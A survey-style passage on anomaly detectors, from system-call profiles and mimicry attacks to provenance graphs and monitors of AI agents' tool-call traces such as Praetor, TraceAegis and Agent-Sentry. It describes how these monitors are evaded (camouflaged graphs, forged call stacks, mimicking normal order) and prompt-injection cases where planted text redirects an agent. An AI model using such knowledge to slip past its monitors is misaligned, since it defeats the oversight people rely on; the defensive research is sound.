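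For each kind of call a program makes, the detector learns what the arguments normally look like. It models the length of a piece of text, the mix of characters in it, its structure (such as a slash followed by letters) and whether a value belongs to a small set of familiar ones. The length model is the simplest. If normal file names have an average length of *μ* and a variance of *σ*², a longer name of length *l* gets the score

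*σ*² / (*l* − *μ*)²

This score is an upper limit on how likely a normal name's length is to be that far from the average. Suppose the average is 20 characters and the variance is 25. A name of 30 characters scores 25/10², or 0.25, while a name of 320 characters scores about 0.0003. Attacks that feed a program overlong text can produce such long names, and padding the text lowers the score further. The detector combines the results of its models into one probability that the call is anomalous, and raises an alarm if that probability is above 50%.

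Wagner and Soto's attacker could make a familiar call with any argument, and this detector takes that freedom away. It can also detect the filler calls that disguise an attack. Inoue and Somayaji note that these calls have no useful effect and often have very odd arguments.

On a standard set of recorded attacks from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the detector caught all 25 attacks on four programs and raised 39 false alarms. A detector using the method of Forrest and colleagues missed three and raised 208 false alarms on the same data. The comparison somewhat favors the new detector, because Mutz and colleagues chose its features by studying how known attacks show up in arguments. The new detector raised 15 false alarms in five days on their own e-mail server.

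Mutz and colleagues also ran the original exploit that Wagner and Soto had modified, and the detector flagged 86 of its calls. They argue that inserting extra calls would not have removed these alarms, because the detector evaluates each call separately. That is right about inserted calls, but Wagner and Soto had also replaced part of the attack with a different action, and Mutz and colleagues did not run that version.

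The method assumes that an attack produces argument values that differ substantially from normal ones. Some of the Lincoln Laboratory attacks didn't, because the intruder simply read secret information that an administrator had left accessible by mistake. The detector missed these attacks because they were ordinary use of the system. An attacker could also copy familiar arguments. For example, if a server acted on behalf of several users during training, an attacker might be able to impersonate any of them without producing an unfamiliar value. Mutz and colleagues suggest running their detector alongside a sequence-based one, so that an attacker would have to evade both.

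Checking arguments took little computing power. A file server making about 210 calls per second showed no noticeable slowdown. In an artificial test with about 3,000 calls per second, processor use rose from roughly 40% to 58%.

### Deriving the profile from the program's code

In 2001, Wagner and Dean proposed deriving the profile from the program's code instead of from recorded traces. An analysis of the code can find every order in which the program could make its calls. This method needs no training period, and it raises no false alarms because a program that runs as written never departs from the profile. An attacker can no longer use any sequence that the profile excludes without being detected.

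How many sequences that rules out depends on how much the model records. Suppose a program uses the same function in two places, and the function makes the calls "b c". At the first place, the program calls "a" before the function and "d" after it. At the second, it calls "x" before and "y" after. This produces the two normal traces from the earlier example, "a b c d" and "x b c y". A model that records only which calls can directly follow each call will also accept "a b c y", although the program can't produce it. Researchers call this an impossible path.

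To reject it, the model must keep a record of where the function was called from until the function finishes. A pushdown automaton can do this because it keeps a stack, a list that gains an entry when a function starts and loses it when the function ends. This precision made checking very slow in 2001. According to Mutz and colleagues, Wagner and Dean reported more than an hour of extra processing for a single sendmail transaction. Giffin, Jha and Miller (2004) recount in *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection* that Wagner and Dean suggested using a less precise model because of this overhead. Giffin, Jha and Miller then built a model from the finished program file, without its source code. Mutz and colleagues credit it with similar precision and acceptable overhead in most cases.

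Even a perfect model of the code accepts everything the code allows, including behavior the programmers should not have allowed. Hofmeyr and colleagues wanted to flag behavior that was legal but not normal, which a code-derived model cannot do. Inoue and Somayaji point out that if two detectors record the same features, the code-derived one accepts every normal trace that the learned one accepts, and others too. It must therefore accept at least as many mimicry attacks. Code-derived detectors resisted mimicry better in practice only because they recorded more features.

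Their best example is a backdoor in ssh, a program for logging in to remote machines. Somayaji and Forrest had shown that a learned profile could detect someone using the backdoor, even though the program already contained it during training. Nobody had used the backdoor then, so its calls were unfamiliar. A model derived from the same copy of the program would have treated the backdoor as legal behavior.

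### Checking where each call came from

When one function calls another, the program stores the address to return to. These stored addresses make up the call stack and show which functions haven't finished. A detector that reads the stack at each system call can tell the two uses of "b c" apart without analyzing the code. The attacker can then no longer join the beginning of one path to the end of another just because both pass through the same function.

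In *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, Gao, Reiter and Song (2004) measured how much this helps. They trained detectors on two file servers and two versions of the Apache web server, using between four and nine million system calls. They picked a common attack and searched exhaustively for the shortest accepted trace that contained it. The more information a detector used, the longer that trace became, and sometimes no such trace existed. On one version of Apache, a 28-call trace containing the attack could still evade a detector that checked return addresses and remembered one earlier step, but no version of the attack could evade the detector when it remembered two.

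A longer trace alone does little to stop an attacker, who can often make as many calls as necessary. But the attack code must also contain all the addresses it has to fake, which took up a few kilobytes in some configurations, and a security hole may not leave that much room. Reading the stack made a large compilation job take about 6% longer, which Gao and colleagues considered moderate enough to recommend always reading it.

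Gao and colleagues also found a serious weakness in this defense. The call stack is in the program's own memory, where an attacker who controls the program can write, and checking it constrains attackers much less if they can forge it. Earlier researchers had largely dismissed the possibility that someone could do this undetected. Gao and colleagues did it on a small test program, against their own versions of two published detectors and against a version written by the inventors of one of them.

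Gao and colleagues did not measure false alarms, which may be the largest drawback of more detailed profiles. They assumed that each detector had seen all of a program's normal behavior in training. This assumption favors the detectors that did best, because a more detailed profile usually takes longer to learn.

The same team, Gao, Reiter and Song, combined the two approaches in *Gray-Box Extraction of Execution Graphs for Anomaly Detection*. They built their model by observing the running program, without analyzing its code, and the model still conforms to the paths the code allows. But in *Exploiting Execution Context for the Detection of Anomalous System Calls* (2007), Mutz, Robertson and colleagues judged that existing techniques were either vulnerable to certain evasion attacks or too resource-intensive to be practical.

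### Making profiles differ between machines

Wagner and Soto's attacker needs to predict the profile. Natural differences between machines make this somewhat harder, as the two profiles of lpr showed, and a defender can add more differences on purpose. Gao and colleagues suggested randomly rearranging a program's functions so that an attacker wouldn't know which addresses to forge. They admitted that attack code already running inside the program could search its memory for the addresses.

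Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, proposed keeping secret which positions in a sequence the detector records. Their detector looks at a long window, say 20 calls, but records only some randomly chosen positions in it, say eight. An attacker who doesn't know the positions must make all 20 calls look normal to be safe. If each machine chose its own positions, even identical machines would have different profiles.

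Leaving out positions also solves the problem of false alarms, which are common with long windows. Inoue and Somayaji measured this on `named`, a program that translates internet names into addresses, with 21 days of training and 12 days of testing. They compared exact windows with the pairs that Forrest and colleagues used in 1996.

| Window length | False alarms per day, exact windows | False alarms per day, pairs | Sequences accepted, exact windows | Sequences accepted, pairs |
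|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.1 | 0.3 | 958 | 9.4 million |
| 10 | 34 | 0.9 | 2,440 | 2.7 trillion |
| 32 | 1,534 | 7.1 | 48,900 | about 10^44 |

The pairs caused far fewer false alarms than exact windows at every length in the table, but they accepted vastly more sequences, giving an attacker more to choose from. Recording only six positions in a window of 32 cut false alarms from 1,534 to 4.4 per day for exact windows, and from 7.1 to 2.0 for pairs.

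The gaps also make the profile accept more traces, so the protection depends on the attacker not knowing where the gaps are. Inoue and Somayaji think an attacker could find them by trial and error but might need thousands of attempts, which would probably alert an administrator. They tested the method on one known exploit, which caused about as many mismatches as before, but not on a mimicry attack. Keeping the positions secret doesn't help if an attack makes exactly the same calls as a complete run from normal use.

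### Was mimicry the right thing to worry about?

In a 2006 paper, Inoue and Somayaji argued that mimicry deserved no more attention than false alarms or the range of attacks a detector can catch, and that improvements against mimicry had made detectors worse on both counts.

Inoue and Somayaji argue that each added feature, such as a return address or an argument, multiplies the number of different patterns a detector can record. A learned profile then needs more training and raises more false alarms, as it does with a longer window. They found that published false-positive rates roughly follow the number of possible patterns, although they concede that the published data are hard to compare. Deriving the profile from the program's code avoids these false alarms, but the detector then misses attacks that use the program's own flaws, including backdoors and faulty login checks.

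They also observe that attackers can bypass nearly every common security measure. A small change to a virus can defeat a virus scanner, and malicious code regularly gets through firewalls. Organizations use these measures anyway because they stop many real threats with little trouble. By this standard, a detector that a skilled attacker could evade might still be well worth having. Inoue and Somayaji recommend combining several simple profiles that record different things, each adjusted to raise few false alarms even if it misses some attacks.

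This is a good argument about the attackers that most organizations face. It is less reassuring when the main concern is a capable attacker who knows about the detector, because such an attacker isn't typical. Combining profiles helps against that attacker only if satisfying all of them at once is much harder than satisfying each one separately, and the 2006 paper doesn't measure how much harder it is.

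### Detectors built on provenance graphs

The next generation of detectors made a much bigger change to what they recorded, by using provenance graphs. A provenance graph shows which processes, files and network connections on a computer affected which others. Each process, file or connection is a node, and each system event linking two of them is an edge.

*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A malicious advertising server took over Firefox through a backdoor. The attacker then started a program with full control of the machine, and this program connected to the attacker's server. Processes started by Firefox normally read a few system files and connect to websites. A browser that leads to an unknown program with full privileges stands out in the graph, even if each event is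 unremarkable by itself.

In a sequence-based detector with a short window, an event drops out of the window after a few calls. A graph can connect an action to something that happened much earlier in a different program, so an attacker can't hide the connection just by waiting or by passing work to another process.

But a complete graph has the same drawback as a complete trace, which is that it hardly ever repeats exactly. The detector has to simplify it. Goyal and colleagues describe the general design with a formula that amounts to raising an alarm when

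*F*(*E*(*N*(*G*))) ≥ *α*

Here *N* breaks the graph *G* into small pieces, *E* turns the pieces into a list of numbers, and *F* measures how far that list is from the nearest list learned from normal activity. The threshold *α* sets how much difference the detector tolerates.

Detectors simplify the graph in different ways. StreamSpot uses the surroundings of each node but reduces files and processes to their types, so it treats a password file like any other file. Unicorn counts how often each kind of piece of the graph occurs and tracks how the counts change over time. ProvDetector looks at paths of up to ten steps and keeps only the most unusual ones. All three discard part of the history that made the graph attractive, much as stide ignores everything outside its window.

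### The 2023 evasion study

Goyal and colleagues tested whether this loss of information would let mimicry attacks through again. They chose five detectors to represent the field: StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, Pagoda and one based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data. They took the attacks from public data sets, including the DARPA exercises. They studied what each detector discards and used this to disguise the attacks, adding ordinary-looking activity while leaving the attack itself unchanged.

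Goyal and colleagues disguised more than 100 attack graphs, and every detector they tested accepted all of them as normal. Running several of the detectors together did not prevent evasion either. Inoue and Somayaji had advised combining profiles of different things, but all five detectors read the same kind of graph, so this result doesn't refute their advice. Goyal and colleagues also adapted their methods to live attacks, to show that the result didn't depend on editing recorded data.

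Goyal and colleagues assume that attackers can perform any number of actions inside the processes they control. Defenders could make the attack harder to disguise by limiting what a process can do, or how much.

Goyal and colleagues tested StreamSpot against two kinds of attack, and the difference in results matters for every later claim of robustness. In the general-purpose attack, a reinforcement learning system searched for changes that would fool StreamSpot. It ran for seven days in various configurations without a single success. The attacks designed with knowledge of StreamSpot succeeded every time. If the study had used only the general-purpose attack, StreamSpot would have looked very secure.

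### Newer detectors and an old attack

Researchers responded with detectors meant to withstand this kind of disguise. *MirGuard* (2025), for example, presents a provenance-based detector designed to resist manipulation of the provenance graph. Researchers also tested two detectors published in 2026 on the 2023 attack.

*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns what range of behavior fits each identity on the system. If an attacker adds harmless activity that doesn't suit a process, the process should look more suspicious. The researchers used software released by Goyal and colleagues to alter one of the DARPA data sets, and they report that detection remained stable.

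ProvFusion, the detector in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), gives each node three scores, based on its attributes, the structure around it and its causal links. It then applies seven decision rules to these scores and raises an alarm if at least four flag the node. Its developers reproduced the 2023 attack by adding between 1,000 and 5,000 edges of camouflage. The malicious activity remained detectable, although the camouflage modestly lowered the detector's Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy that runs from −1 to 1 and reflects both missed attacks and false alarms.

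The votes did not fully separate malicious nodes from harmless ones, however. A sample of the detector's scores includes six malicious nodes with five votes each, one harmless node with five, and another with six. Raising the threshold enough to clear both harmless nodes would also have cleared all six malicious ones.

Both tests reran an attack designed to defeat five older systems, so neither involved an attacker who had adapted to the new detector. ProvAgent's developers attribute their result to a mismatch between the added activity and the identity of the process, but the 2023 attack came before their detector, and its designers had no particular reason to make it pass that check. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) likewise observe that earlier evasion methods largely do not address newer detectors that judge individual nodes in context.

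The tests show that an attacker can't download the 2023 software and expect it to work on these two detectors, which is useful because many attackers rely on existing tools. But StreamSpot also resisted an attack that wasn't designed for it, then failed completely against one that was. Testing ProvAgent and ProvFusion against an adaptive attacker would require studying each detector as closely as Goyal and colleagues studied the original five, and using that knowledge to attack it. Detectors that resist the 2023 attack may also not resist newer ones. *Marlin* (2024), which describes a detector based on expert knowledge, mentions a follow-up called ProvNinja that aims to make stealthy attacks less conspicuous.

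### When the records are incomplete or false

Apart from the forged call stacks, the attacks so far leave the log accurate, but the detector misclassifies it. An attacker might also delete or falsify the log, and very little of the research deals with this.

*Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (Heinzl and Nissl, October 2026) surveys what intrusion detectors assume about time and evidence. Heinzl and Nissl checked 160 papers in full. They conclude that neither learned detectors nor hand-written rules were inherently robust to ordinary evasion in the settings researchers had tested. They cite the study by Goyal and colleagues and an analysis of public detection rules, many of which fail to match after a small change to a command.

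They also found detectors whose time windows are too short for the attacks they are meant to catch. One, CrossGuard, examines 15 minutes of activity at a time, but the steps of the attack in its own test environment were 45 to 75 minutes apart, so no window could contain two of them. CrossGuard relies on another, unspecified system to connect the windows. Tan and Maxion found the same problem in stide, whose windows are measured in system calls instead of minutes.

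Of 38 papers on detectors from the provenance-graph era, 28 either assume that the recording system or its logs are trustworthy, or exclude tampering. None of the 38 identifies which of its conclusions would still hold if someone had deleted, delayed or forged some records. Heinzl and Nissl found robustness tests for disguised behavior, but none for altered records. Assuming that the log is trustworthy is even harder to justify when an AI agent's own harness writes it.

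Records can go missing without any attacker, for instance when the recording system is overloaded. The effect on detection is hard to predict. One or two missing events can change how the detector EagleEye classifies a pattern, according to its developers. Another detector, HOLMES, still flagged an attack when some of the relevant events were missing. Heinzl and Nissl looked at 52 papers on detectors that use such records, and none stated under what conditions its results would still hold if records arrived late or not at all.

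Logging systems can seal records once they are stored, which makes later tampering visible. But an event can still be lost before it reaches the log. Consistent timestamps don't prove that the records are genuine, because forged timestamps can also be consistent.

An absent record is also ambiguous. If the log shows no login, either nobody logged in or the record is missing. A detector that treats these cases as the same assumes that its log is complete. Other evidence, such as a trace of the login on a second machine, can sometimes settle the question. If an attacker controls every source of records, the records alone can't show that an unrecorded event took place.

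## How are AI agents' action histories scored for regularity?

A detector can learn a normal profile only if normal behavior repeats. Ordinary programs repeat their behavior because their code rarely changes. An AI agent's model picks each step anew instead of following fixed code, so the agent may solve the same task differently the next time. Cho and colleagues nevertheless found that agents' steps tend to follow one another in a limited number of ways, and several detectors for agents rely on this regularity.

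### From traces to an automaton

Cho and colleagues first reduce every message in a trace to a label. If a message contains a tool call, the label is usually the tool's name without its arguments. Some agents type free-form commands instead, which the researchers group by purpose. For example, they sorted the 175 different commands in the traces of SWE-agent, a coding agent, into a few categories such as search, edit and execute.

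They then build an automaton, a set of states with permitted steps between them. They start with a tree that contains every training trace and branches wherever two traces differ. Next, they merge all points that follow the same label. In the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches are separate points in the tree, but merging turns them into one state. The automaton can then go from search to edit and back any number of times. Finally, they delete any step that occurred only once in training, unless it is the only way out of its state.

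The finished automaton has one state for each label plus a starting state, for a total of 7 to 43 across the twelve datasets. Apart from the deleted steps, it accepts the same traces as stide would with a window of two, because both record only which labels have directly followed which. It would therefore accept "a b c y" from the earlier example.

This short memory lets the automaton handle new traces. In the SWE-agent data, 82% of the 2,000 traces took a path that no other trace took, so a list of complete traces would have been nearly useless as a profile. Yet on every dataset, the automaton could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in traces held back from training. It also rejected at least 99.9% of the traces whose steps had been shuffled. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the researchers deleted a single step from traces of a telecom customer-service agent, the automaton accepted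 39% of the altered traces.

### How predictable is the next step?

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the next step is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. Cho and colleagues measured entropy on three of their datasets, first without any context and then with the previous label known.

| Dataset | No context | Previous label known | Reduction |
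|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2.16 bits | 1.06 bits | 51% |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 1.98 bits | 0.63 bits | 68% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 1.69 bits | 0.74 bits | 56% |

Some of the regularity that these reductions show comes from turn-taking. In the SWE-agent data, half of the steps are messages sent back to the agent, typically the output of its last command, and two of these messages never come in a row. The trace must therefore alternate almost perfectly between the agent's commands and the replies. Knowing whose turn it is removes one bit of uncertainty, out of a total reduction of only 1.10 bits on this dataset.

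The agent's own choices follow a real pattern, but a much weaker one than "51%" suggests. If the replies contribute almost no uncertainty, the average of 1.06 bits per step comes to about 2.1 bits per command, or roughly a choice among four equally likely options. Also knowing the previous command, two steps back, lowers this to about 1.6 bits.

### The cross-entropy score

An automaton that only accepts or rejects treats a common step and a rare one alike. Cho and colleagues therefore also count how often each step occurred in training and use the counts to score new traces. If *C*(*q*, *a*) is the number of times label *a* followed state *q*, *C*(*q*) is the total number of steps out of *q*, and there are *n* labels in all, the estimated probability of *a* is

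*P*(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *a*) + 1) / (*C*(*q*) + *n*)

The added 1 gives a small probability to steps that never occurred. The surprise of a step is −log₂ *P*, so a step with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit. The cross-entropy of a trace is its average surprise per step:

CE = −(1/*T*) × Σ log₂ *P*(*aₜ* | *qₜ*)

Here *T* is the number of steps, *aₜ* is the label at step *t*, and *qₜ* is the state just before it.

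Consider an agent that files expense claims and has four labels: read, categorize, submit and email. Suppose its training data consist of 28 traces that cover 60 receipts. (The counts are invented, and the replies are left out for simplicity.) The agent always reads a receipt, categorizes it, and then either reads another or submits the claim. A harmless new trace with two receipts would get these scores:

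| Step | Count in training | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| read (first step) | 28 of 28 | 29/32 = 0.91 | 0.14 bits |
| categorize, after read | 60 of 60 | 61/64 = 0.95 | 0.07 bits |
| read, after categorize | 32 of 60 | 33/64 = 0.52 | 0.96 bits |
| categorize, after read | 60 of 60 | 61/64 = 0.95 | 0.07 bits |
| submit, after categorize | 28 of 60 | 29/64 = 0.45 | 1.14 bits |

The total is 2.38 bits over five steps, so the cross-entropy is 0.48 bits per step. Most of the total comes from the agent's one real decision, whether any receipts remain.

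If the agent submitted a claim straight after reading a receipt, that step would have a probability of 1/64 and a surprise of six bits. This would stand out in a trace of five steps, but it would raise the average of a 100-step trace by only about 0.06 bits. Cho and colleagues also record the largest surprise in each trace, which a long trace doesn't dilute. Neither score would change if the agent submitted the claim with a false amount, because the amount is an argument.

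### Does an unusual trace mean a failed task?

Cho and colleagues used their automaton mainly to predict which runs would fail. Whether the automaton could follow a run did not help predict failure, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Scores based only on the cross-entropy of the steps had an AUROC of 0.72 on SWE-smith but 0.45 on SWE-agent, which is slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC on SWE-agent rose to 0.81 when they trained a classifier on further details for each state, such as message length and error frequency. Much of the predictive power on that dataset therefore came from information that a pure sequence detector ignores.

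One of their datasets, ATBench, labels traces as safe or unsafe instead of as successes or failures. On it, a classifier using the full set of features reached an AUROC of 0.89, while a simpler one using only statistics of the label sequence reached 0.70. The two classifiers differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate what the extra details add, but it is consistent with the SWE-agent result.

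They also tested a monitor with two simple rules, one of which looks for agents that are looping. It flagged 95.5% of the failing SWE-agent runs, on average about a third of the way through, and 86% of its alerts were correct. But 84% of all the SWE-agent runs failed, so flagging every run would have been correct 84% of the time.

### One automaton for four models

Three of the datasets contain customer-service traces from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did the same tasks with the same tools. A single automaton that Cho and colleagues built from all four models' traces could follow every step of new traces from each model. They take this as evidence that the harness and the tasks shape the pattern of steps more than the model does.

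A stricter test is to build the automaton from one model's traces and replay another's. The automaton followed 96% to 99% of the steps on average. This is still high, but if a single unfamiliar step were enough to trigger an alert, even a few percent could cause many false alarms. The models also differed in how often they took each step. A failure predictor trained on one model had a mean AUROC of 0.88 on that model's runs and 0.79 on the other models' runs.

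Turn-taking probably explains part of the agreement, because every model must wait for a tool's result or a customer's answer. The tools also impose some order, since an agent can't change a booking before looking it up. The agreement helps an overseer who wants to keep one profile after switching models. But a familiar sequence may be weak evidence about the model that produced it, since four different models produced nearly the same set of steps.

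### Praetor: an automaton with limits on arguments

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a detector that builds directly on the work of Forrest and colleagues. Praetor sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call before the tool runs, and blocks any call that doesn't fit the profile. Stide, by contrast, could only raise an alarm, and pH could only delay a program.

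Praetor's automaton uses a longer history than that of Cho and colleagues. Each state consists of the latest tool call and up to three calls before it, so Praetor judges a new call by up to four preceding calls, which corresponds to a window of five in stide. Praetor also removes any state with fewer than three recorded steps out of it, on the grounds that rare states give unreliable estimates. Warrender and colleagues had found that treating rare sequences as suspicious worked badly for system calls.

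Each permitted step also has limits on its arguments:

- A number must fall within the range that occurred in training, widened by 5% at each end.
- A piece of text must be close enough in meaning to the training examples. A small language model turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, and Praetor measures how far the new list is from the average of the old ones.
- A sensitive argument, such as a file path, must exactly match a value from training.

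Suppose a customer-service agent always reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. If planted text tells it to send an email straight after reading the ticket, Praetor blocks the call because that step isn't in the automaton. If the agent follows the usual order but sends the email to an unfamiliar address, Praetor can still block the call because of the address argument.

Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a public collection of attacks on agents. In three structured workflows (customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration), 79.0% of attacks succeeded without any defense. Aegis, a firewall that examines each call separately, lowered this to 12.8%, and Praetor lowered it to 2.2%. Praetor did worse on agents with more varied work. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent, for an average of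 5.6% across all five agents. Praetor's median delay was 2.2 milliseconds per call, most of it spent comparing text.

Some of this success did not depend on the order of the agent's actions. In the customer-service workflow, Praetor stopped 42% of the multi-step attempts to steal data because they ended with a tool the agent had never used in training. A list of permitted tools would have stopped those too. The share was 15% for the operating-system agent, which had three times as many tools.

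When Dang turned off the check on text, one of the limits on arguments, the success rate of attacks that use tampered tools rose from 3.0% to 18.5%. Dang concludes that the automaton's structure narrows the attacker's options, but that exact matching of sensitive arguments is needed to stop the attacks that remain. Mutz and colleagues had likewise improved on sequence-based detection of system calls by checking arguments.

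Praetor wrongly caused 2 of 100 harmless tasks to fail. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. Training on 5,000 traces instead of 500 lowered the failure rate to 0.2%, and attacks still rarely succeeded (2.6%). After Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools, 24% of harmless tasks failed. Reducing this to 3.8% took 350 human approvals, which Dang estimates to be almost nine hours of work.

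Praetor also has the old tradeoff over window length. On a special set of attacks that each began with a few ordinary calls, it stopped none when it remembered one earlier call, about half with two, and all with three. Longer memories made more harmless tasks fail, 3.2% with four earlier calls and 7.1% with five. Dang calls three the best setting for structured work. But all these attacks began with the same number of ordinary calls, so the best setting may be specific to this test, much as stide's famous window of six came from a single trace.

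### TraceAegis: checking order and then meaning

Agents can often do several steps in any order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic's agent that reads a patient's symptoms, recommends departments and collects a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopedics and psychiatry, and the agent can collect the two checklists in either order. A detector that matches windows exactly would need training examples of both orders.

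TraceAegis deals with this by sorting the tools into levels. Tools that occur in either order go on the same level, and tools that must come earlier go on a higher one. It then splits each trace into short units that pass down through the levels. The patient's trace becomes one unit from the symptoms to orthopedics and another from the symptoms to psychiatry. A new trace passes the order check if all its units are familiar.

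The second check is for meaning, using a rule that a language model writes for each unit after reading the training traces. One such rule is that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopedics. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the calls are in a normal order but don't fit the rule. TraceAegis flags a trace that fails either check.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic's agent and on an agent that handles purchasing requests for a car manufacturer. Each had 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar order, and the other half had a familiar order but altered content. The researchers report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

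F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Researchers ran TraceAegis with five language models and compared it with asking each model to find the anomalies on its own.

| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
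| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

TraceAegis helped every model, especially those that did badly alone. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might benefit less. The published figures imply that about half of the test traces were abnormal, which makes precision look higher than it would be in real use.

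The two checks depend on each other. Without the levels, F1 on the clinic's traces fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3, because the language model was summarizing visits to several departments at once and its rules became muddled. Without the rules, F1 fell only to about 0.9. The structure of the work was useful mainly because it helped the language model write sensible rules about content.

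Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a system for finding software vulnerabilities at a technology company, where an internal team had deliberately disrupted the agent's work. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. They call this 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall. They don't report how many ordinary sequences TraceAegis flagged in that test.

### Agent-Sentry: where each argument came from

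An argument can be familiar and still be wrong for the task. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that sometimes has good reason to email a colleague named Lily. In one test, the user asks the agent only to delete a calendar event, but planted text instructs it to email Lily a message from the attacker. A list of permitted addresses can't solve this, because including Lily lets the attack through and excluding her blocks the agent's legitimate emails to her.

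Agent-Sentry records the source of every tool-call argument, which may be the user's request, a trusted tool such as the contact list, or an untrusted one such as incoming email. These records form a provenance graph of the agent's session, with tool calls replacing the processes and files that the earlier detectors tracked. An attacker who plants text can choose its wording, but the text still has to reach the agent through an untrusted source.

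Whenever the agent is about to change something, such as by sending a message or making a payment, Agent-Sentry applies up to three checks:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features of the graph, including the preceding tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It allows calls below 33%, blocks those from 66% up and passes the rest on.
2. A list of familiar values allows the call if its sensitive arguments are known and come from trusted sources.
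3. A language model compares any remaining call with what the user asked for.

In the example with Lily, her address came from an untrusted source, so the first two checks leave the call undecided. The language model then blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

The classifier learns from both harmless traces and successful attacks, so Agent-Sentry, unlike stide, is not a pure anomaly detector. Training on attacks probably makes it better at recognizing similar ones, but could also give it some of signature-based detection's weakness against new kinds of attack.

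Sequeira and colleagues collected 3,299 harmless traces and 2,081 successful attacks from seven agents. On traces held back from training, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of the harmless ones and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. Only 3.1% of the decisions needed the language model. On the original tasks of two public benchmarks, the same detector still blocked 90.9% of the attacks but allowed only 64.4% of the harmless traces.

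They attribute this drop partly to how people phrase requests. In the public benchmarks, a user might say "read the file and pay the bill", so the account number comes entirely from the file. In most of the training data, the user stated at least one important detail directly. When a user delegates more of the task, a harmless trace looks like an attack because its arguments come from the same kinds of sources as an attack's.

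A version with handwritten tests in place of the learned classifier did better on the benchmarks. The paper's headline figures, 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless traces allowed, come from testing this version on the same traces used to fit its rules. On traces held back from fitting, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless traces.

With a carefully tuned prompt, the language model alone did nearly as well as the combined system, allowing 98.0% of the harmless traces in the researchers' own data and blocking 95.4% of the attacks. With a basic prompt, it allowed only 82.0% and blocked 75.5%. Using it for every decision would add about 2.4 seconds per trace, compared with 0.07 seconds for the combined system. The structural checks therefore save time and make the results depend less on the prompt, but they add little accuracy when the prompt is well tuned.

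Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to label where each argument came from, and can only partly verify these labels by searching for the value in the text the agent had read. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable labels can mislead the detector. They also list mimicry as an open weakness, since a careful attack might match both the usual structure and what the user appears to want.

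### Models that read the whole trace

Other detectors do not use an explicit automaton. The detector in *TrajAD* is a language model with four billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 60,000 traces to find the first step where something went wrong. Its developers made the abnormal half of the data by inserting mistakes, loops and unnecessary steps into good traces. The detector averaged an F1 of 0.82 over normal and abnormal traces, compared with 0.70 for the same model before fine-tuning, and identified the faulty step in 54% of cases.

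Hidden Markov models are little used here, although they had the best accuracy in the older comparison by Warrender and colleagues. Cho and colleagues tested them with the same number of states as their automaton, and the two kinds of model followed the traces about equally well. But hidden states have no labels, so a person investigating an alert can't easily tell what the agent was doing at that point.

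### How tool calls compare with system calls

All these detectors use tool calls instead of system calls. The harness or a gateway in front of the tools records the tool calls, whereas the operating system recorded the system calls. Each profile describes one agent with a particular set of tools and instructions, just as the old profiles described one program on one machine.

| Detector | What it treats as a step | How it uses arguments | Normal profile | Built to catch |
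|---|---|---|---|---|
| stide | System call | Ignores them | List of exact windows | Break-ins |
| Automaton of Cho and colleagues | Tool name or type of message | Ignores them | Pairs of adjacent labels, with counts | Failed tasks |
| Praetor | Tool call | Limits the range, meaning or exact value | Automaton that remembers four calls | Hijacking |
| TraceAegis | Tool call | Checks them against written rules | Levels of tools, plus the rules | Abnormal order or content |
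| Agent-Sentry | Tool call | Traces their sources | Classifier and list of known values | Hijacking |
| TrajAD | Thought, action and observation | Reads them as text | Fine-tuned language model | Errors and wasted steps |

The name of a tool call can reveal much less than the name of a system call. An operating system offers a fixed set of fairly narrow requests, but developers can make a tool as broad as they like. In the SWE-smith data, a single label covers every command the agent types into a command line, so a detector that records only that label can't distinguish listing files from deleting them. Splitting that label into narrower ones would help, but the profile would then need more training data, as it did when researchers added features to system-call detectors.

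Agent traces are also much shorter than system-call traces, which often have about a thousand entries. The harmless traces of the clinic's agent averaged fewer than five tool calls. A window of six would be longer than most of these traces, so stide would accept only exact repeats. Coding agents produce longer traces, averaging 87 steps for SWE-agent.

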